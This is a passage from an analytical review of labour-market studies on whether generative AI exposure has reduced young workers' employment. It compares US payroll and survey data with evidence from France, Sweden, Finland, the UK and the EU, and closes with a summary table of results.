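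Lambert and Schindler's regressions partly test Deming's argument. They include a term for the interaction between the two exposures, which should be negative if occupations exposed to both lost more junior hires than the separate effects predict. The term is close to zero in three of their four main comparisons. In the fourth, for hires by state and occupation, it is positive (0.66 points, with a standard error of 0.23), so the combined fall was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. These results count against a strong interaction up to 2025. But Deming's argument is about firms that had put their work into digital form or given it to AI, and the exposure scores don't show which firms had done so.

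## Do other US data and other countries show the same pattern?

The ADP records cover only firms that use ADP's payroll services, so part of the 19% gap among young workers could be specific to those firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey (ACS), a large household survey. They compared 2022 with 2024 and averaged the monthly ADP figures to match the survey's yearly ones. In the ADP data, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell 13.2 percentage points behind employment in the least exposed. In the survey, it fell 2.2 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1 points.

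That interval includes zero, so the survey alone doesn't show that young people in exposed jobs fell behind. But it excludes a gap close to 13 points, so sampling error in the survey can't explain why the two sources differ. ADP's focus on full-time employees doesn't explain it either, because the gap was only 1.9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues limited the survey to similar workers.

### Why the payroll records show a larger gap

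The two sources agree in some sectors and contradict each other in others. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers.

| Sector | ADP | ACS | 95% interval for ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

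In professional, information and financial services, the survey agrees with the payroll records. These sectors make up about a third of the ADP sample, while education and health make up 13% and public administration less than 2%. Schools, hospitals and government employ a much larger share of the country's workers than of the sample, so the ADP total gives too much weight to the sectors where employment of young people has fallen most. This weighting can't fully explain why the two sources disagree, because they also disagree about what happened within education, health and public administration.

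Young people who would once have taken an office job at a bank may now take one at a hospital or a public agency. The job losses in the ADP records would then be real but largely offset by gains at other employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are particularly concerned about this kind of reallocation, and they warn against assuming that the gap they found is the same size across the whole economy.

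The survey's totals are also hard to compare across years. Each respondent stands for a certain number of people, and the Census Bureau changed these weights for 2024 after improving its estimates of migration. Suppose the survey includes 1,000 people in an occupation in both 2022 and 2024. If each stands for 100 people in 2022 and 110 in 2024, estimated employment rises by 10%. The Census Bureau therefore advises researchers to compare percentages and averages instead of totals where they can, but the exposure gap depends on changes in totals.

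Without the survey weights, the overall gap grows from 2.2 to 4.7 points, and the lead of exposed young workers in education, health and public administration shrinks by about half. Unweighted counts aren't clearly better, since they ignore differences in how many people each respondent represents. With or without weights, the national gap up to 2024 was much smaller than the one in the ADP records.

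Sample size also limits what the survey can show. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to group industries into five broad sectors to have at least 500 respondents in each cell, and the intervals for the two sectors in the table are still about 28 points wide.

### How unemployment can stay flat while exposed jobs disappear

The monthly Current Population Survey is smaller still, but it interviews the same people several times and so shows how they move in and out of work. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco averaged the survey's data over 12 months and sorted occupations into three exposure groups instead of five to reduce noise. The share of employed 20–24-year-olds working in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Employment in the other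 groups of workers held steady or rose.

People of that age make up about 9% of the labour force. Even if every lost job had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 points:

0.9 × 0.09 = 0.08 percentage points

Atkinson and Yamco found no increase in the rate at which young people in exposed jobs became unemployed. Unemployed people who had worked in exposed jobs also found new work about as often as others. But the rate at which young people entering the labour force found highly exposed work in their first month has fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023, while the rate for the least exposed work held steady. This matches the payroll records, in which the gap opened because employers hired fewer people.

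A fall in hiring need not raise unemployment, as in this invented example of 100 graduates from each of two years.

| | Earlier class | Later class |
|---|---|---|
| In exposed jobs | 60 | 50 |
| In other jobs | 30 | 37 |
| Unemployed | 5 | 5 |
| Not looking for work | 5 | 8 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.3% | 5.4% |

Employment in exposed jobs falls by a sixth, but the unemployment rate barely changes because most of the affected graduates take other jobs and the rest stop looking for work.

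Comparing unemployment between occupations doesn't solve this problem, because the survey records an unemployed person's last job, not the one they want. A computer science graduate who waited tables as a student and can't find programming work counts as an unemployed waiter. Atkinson and Yamco therefore chose not to use occupation to measure unemployed people's exposure.

Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who have left education. They compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than at other times. They also calculated a broader rate that includes graduates who want a job but aren't actively searching, which is almost two points higher than the standard rate. Neither rate rose significantly in summer 2026, whether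 they compared recent graduates with earlier classes, older graduates or young people without degrees.

These results make a sudden collapse in graduates' job prospects in 2026 unlikely. They are less informative about a slow decline, because AI may already have reduced hiring in several of the earlier summers used for comparison. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 rose more in occupations where remote work is common, which fits the remote work explanation better than the AI one.

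### Layoffs and vacancies across all ages

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 US workers for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, people put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. To see whether such fears matched events, the researchers compared 85 groups of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, using job advertisements up to February 2025 and the Current Population Survey up to November 2025. They used exposure scores to predict how many workers in each group use AI, so that firms adopting AI in a crisis wouldn't distort the results.

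Vacancies fell 2.7% (standard error 2.7 points) in occupations where predicted AI use was 10 percentage points higher, relative to other occupations. The share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 points (standard error 0.12). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Hartley and colleagues conclude that the confidence intervals rule out anything close to mass displacement.

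The job-loss estimate rules out increases above about 0.37 percentage points a month, but it still allows for a large relative increase. Only about 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a typical month, so an increase of 0.37 points would raise job loss by a third. The estimates also cover workers of all ages, so a fall in employment limited to beginners would hardly affect them.

Hartley and colleagues did find a significant effect in one of their checks. When they used Anthropic's exposure measure, which is based on Claude use, vacancies fell by 11% for every 10 points of predicted use. The researchers distrust this estimate because firms may use AI most where they are already under pressure to cut costs.

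The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics used the same exposure measure and the same source of vacancy data, and found that the decline in exposed occupations began before 2022. A simple before-and-after comparison counts the continuation of that decline as a change that followed ChatGPT.

It found that junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel, but the comparison doesn't include less exposed occupations, so it can't show whether junior vacancies did better there.

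### France

In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations, and Bergeaud and colleagues found that contract terminations have fallen too. As in the United States, fewer people have started jobs and fewer have left them. The finding on hires concerns permanent contracts, so some young people may have started on temporary ones instead.

Total employment at firms that use AI intensively has moved in line with employment at other firms, but many of those other firms use AI too. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of firms with at least 20 employees in manufacturing, construction and some services. In early 2026, 67% of these firms used generative AI. The share was 64% among the smallest firms and more than 80% among those with 500 or more staff. Comparing intensive users with other firms therefore mostly shows the effect of using AI more,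 at a time when only 31% of users had seen productivity gains.

### Sweden and Finland

Sweden has better data for this question than the United States because its employers report every employee to the authorities each month, and the records include age and occupation. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses these records and 4.6 million job advertisements from the country's largest recruitment site.

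They began with the advertisements, and tried to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. The Swedish central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Their model is:

ln(*ads*) = α + γ + β₁(*High* × *AfterRates*) + β₂(*High* × *AfterGPT*) + ε

*High* equals 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations, *AfterRates* equals 1 from April 2022 and *AfterGPT* equals 1 from December 2022. α and γ are occupation and month fixed effects. β₁ is −0.127, so advertisements in exposed occupations fell about 12% relative to those in other occupations after the rate rise. β₂ is −0.062, a further relative fall of about 6% after ChatGPT, but this estimate is not statistically significant.

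Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the fall in vacancies mainly reflects higher interest rates. However, they also found almost no correlation (0.04) between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to interest rates, so it is unclear why higher rates would have reduced vacancies more in exposed occupations. The timing of the fall also depends on which exposure scores are used. With the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, more of the fall comes after ChatGPT's release.

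The Swedish employment results are closer to those of the payroll study. Lodefalk and colleagues compared jobs within the same employer and month, separately for six age groups. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. It had fallen almost as much (4.9%) among people aged 26 to 30, perhaps because Swedes often graduate later, and had risen 1.3% among those over 50. The fall for the youngest group is close to the latest within-firm estimates from ADP (5.3 to 6.8 log points for the most exposed quintile) and much smaller than the 19% headline estimate.

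Trends in exposed and less exposed jobs were not parallel before ChatGPT in any age group, which weakens the case that AI is responsible for the decline. But for workers under 31, exposed jobs had been growing relative to less exposed ones, so they would have kept rising if the old trend had continued. Most of the decline happened in 2024 and 2025, so it averages only 1% for the youngest workers over the whole period since ChatGPT. AI explains that timing better than the interest rate rises of 2022 do.

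Finland does not show the same pattern. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the main analyses of the ADP study with a national income register that covers nearly all private-sector employees, about 1.3 million people a month. Up to September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 30 fell slightly, but by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations. The result was the same when occupations were sorted by how much people use Claude for automation. In the within-firm comparison, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose slightly, if at all.

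Low use of AI is unlikely to explain the Finnish result. The share of employed Finns who used generative AI at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, about the level Hartley and colleagues found in the United States.

In a policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence Has Not Impacted Youth Labor Market Outcomes in Finland* (2026), Kauhanen and Rouvinen attribute the Finnish result to the Nordic labour market model and strong employment protection, which they argue cushion technological shocks. But young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen in Denmark and in Sweden, which has similar institutions. Employment protection also helps people who already have a job, not those applying for their first. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that Swedish protection may have contributed to the age pattern, because it encourages firms that cut back to keep their longest-serving staff.

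The different results could also come from how the studies measure exposure. The Swedish index ranks authors, statisticians and software developers near the top. The Finnish study converts American scores for 923 occupations into scores for 410 Finnish ones, which blurs some differences between occupations. Applying one index to both registers would show how much the choice of index matters. The results could also differ because the Swedish records include public employers, which the Finnish study leaves out.

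The Finnish results on pay have changed. In an earlier brief, *The Effects of Generative AI Are Not Yet Visible* (2024), Kauhanen and Rouvinen found that earnings had grown faster in exposed occupations during the first 20 months after ChatGPT's release. By 2025 they found no lasting difference at any age.

### The United Kingdom

Klein Teeselink (2025), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, compared British firms and occupations by their exposure to generative AI from 2021 to 2025. A firm's exposure is the average score of its employees' occupations, as Klein Teeselink explains in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. More and less exposed firms followed similar trends until ChatGPT's release, then gradually diverged, and the more exposed firms hired fewer people, paid less and employed fewer juniors.

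The effect on junior jobs is small. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen, Klein Teeselink found 0.4% fewer junior positions for each standard deviation increase in AI exposure, and a negligible change in senior positions. The effects are concentrated in well-paid industries and occupations, where they could be much larger.

Klein Teeselink doesn't take the results as proof that AI has replaced anyone. Firms may have cut hiring because they don't know how many people they will need in a few years. If so, hiring could recover once they are more certain, even if AI keeps improving.

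Another British study, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), estimates that there were 5.5% fewer job advertisements in the second quarter of 2025 than there would have been if earlier hiring patterns had continued. It also finds that the extra pay for AI-exposed tasks was about 12% lower in 2023/24 than in 2017. The pay comparison starts five years before ChatGPT, so some of that decline probably has other causes.

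### Are young people avoiding exposed jobs?

Young people's employment may be falling partly because they are avoiding jobs they expect AI to take, but most of these studies treat the fall as a drop in demand for young workers. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe a study of the Swiss apprenticeship market by Goller and colleagues. After ChatGPT's release, young people searched much less for apprenticeships that require strong cognitive and language skills. The quality of applicants fell for exposed roles such as commercial clerk, although the number of contracts signed didn't fall at first.

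If the same happened elsewhere, employers in exposed occupations might have hired fewer young people partly because fewer good ones applied. But a shortage of applicants should raise starting pay, and Azar and colleagues found that junior pay in exposed US jobs had fallen behind. Young people's reluctance to apply is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in the United States.

According to an Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo, the adjustment has also come mainly through "hiring and entry" rather than the displacement of existing staff. This doesn't show whether employers or applicants caused the change.

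### Comparing the European Union with the United States

National studies can differ because of their data as much as because of the countries they cover. Bagnoli and colleagues used one source, Revelio's résumé records, for large firms in both the European Union and the United States from January 2021 to October 2025. They define career stages by rank, not age. The first three rows of the table show how employment at each rank changed after October 2022. The last two rows show how far the most exposed quintile fell behind the least exposed within the same firms.

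| Measure | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level, all jobs | −8.1% | −8.6% |
| Junior level, all jobs | −6.4% | −7.2% |
| Associate level, all jobs | +17.2% | +10.3% |
| Entry level, exposure gap | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior level, exposure gap | −4.0% | −5.3% |

The results for the two regions are very similar, but some firms are in both samples. These include multinationals with more than 300 positions in each region, which may follow one hiring policy everywhere. The growth at associate level could also come from people hired as beginners in 2021 and 2022 being promoted, which would shrink the lower ranks if firms didn't replace them.

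Bagnoli and colleagues' choice of exposure measure is a more serious weakness. They tested three measures on the 30 large US companies in the Dow Jones index. With the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, junior-level employment fell by 5.4% in the least exposed quintile and 9.2% in the most exposed. With a measure based on the tone of news coverage about AI and each task, the falls were 1.9% and 12.4%. They used the news measure for the main analysis because it put the declines in the expected order. Choosing a measure for how well it matches falling employment makes exposure more likely to appear to predict falling employment. News coverage may also turn negative about a job because people are already losing work in it.

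The junior share also fell in the 41-country study by Chandar and Klein Teeselink, though mainly because senior employment grew.

### The results side by side

The figures below measure different things, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Source | Country | Period | Group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ADP | US | 2022–24 | Aged 22–25 | Employment, most against least exposed | −13.2 points |
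| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ACS | US | 2022–24 | Aged 22–25 | Employment, most against least exposed | −2.2 points, not significant |
| Atkinson and Yamco | US | 2022–25 | Aged 20–24 | Exposed jobs' share of employment | 16.4% → 15.5% |
| Fairlie and Wu | US | Summers 2022–26 | Graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment | No significant rise |
| Hartley and colleagues | US | 2021–25 | All ages | Vacancies and job loss | No significant change |
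| Liberty Street Economics | US | 2018–25 | Junior against senior | Vacancies in exposed jobs | No clear divergence |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | France | Since late 2022 | Young people | Permanent hires | Larger fall in exposed jobs |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Sweden | 2019–25 | Aged 22–25 | Employment within employers | −5.5% |
| Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Finland | 2021–25 | Aged 22–30 | Employment by exposure | No divergence |
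| Klein Teeselink | UK | 2021–25 | Junior staff | Positions, per standard deviation of exposure | −0.4% |
| Bagnoli and colleagues | EU | 2021–25 | Entry-level staff | Employment within large firms | −3.2% |
| Bagnoli and colleagues | US | 2021–25 | Entry-level staff | Employment within large firms | −3.1% |
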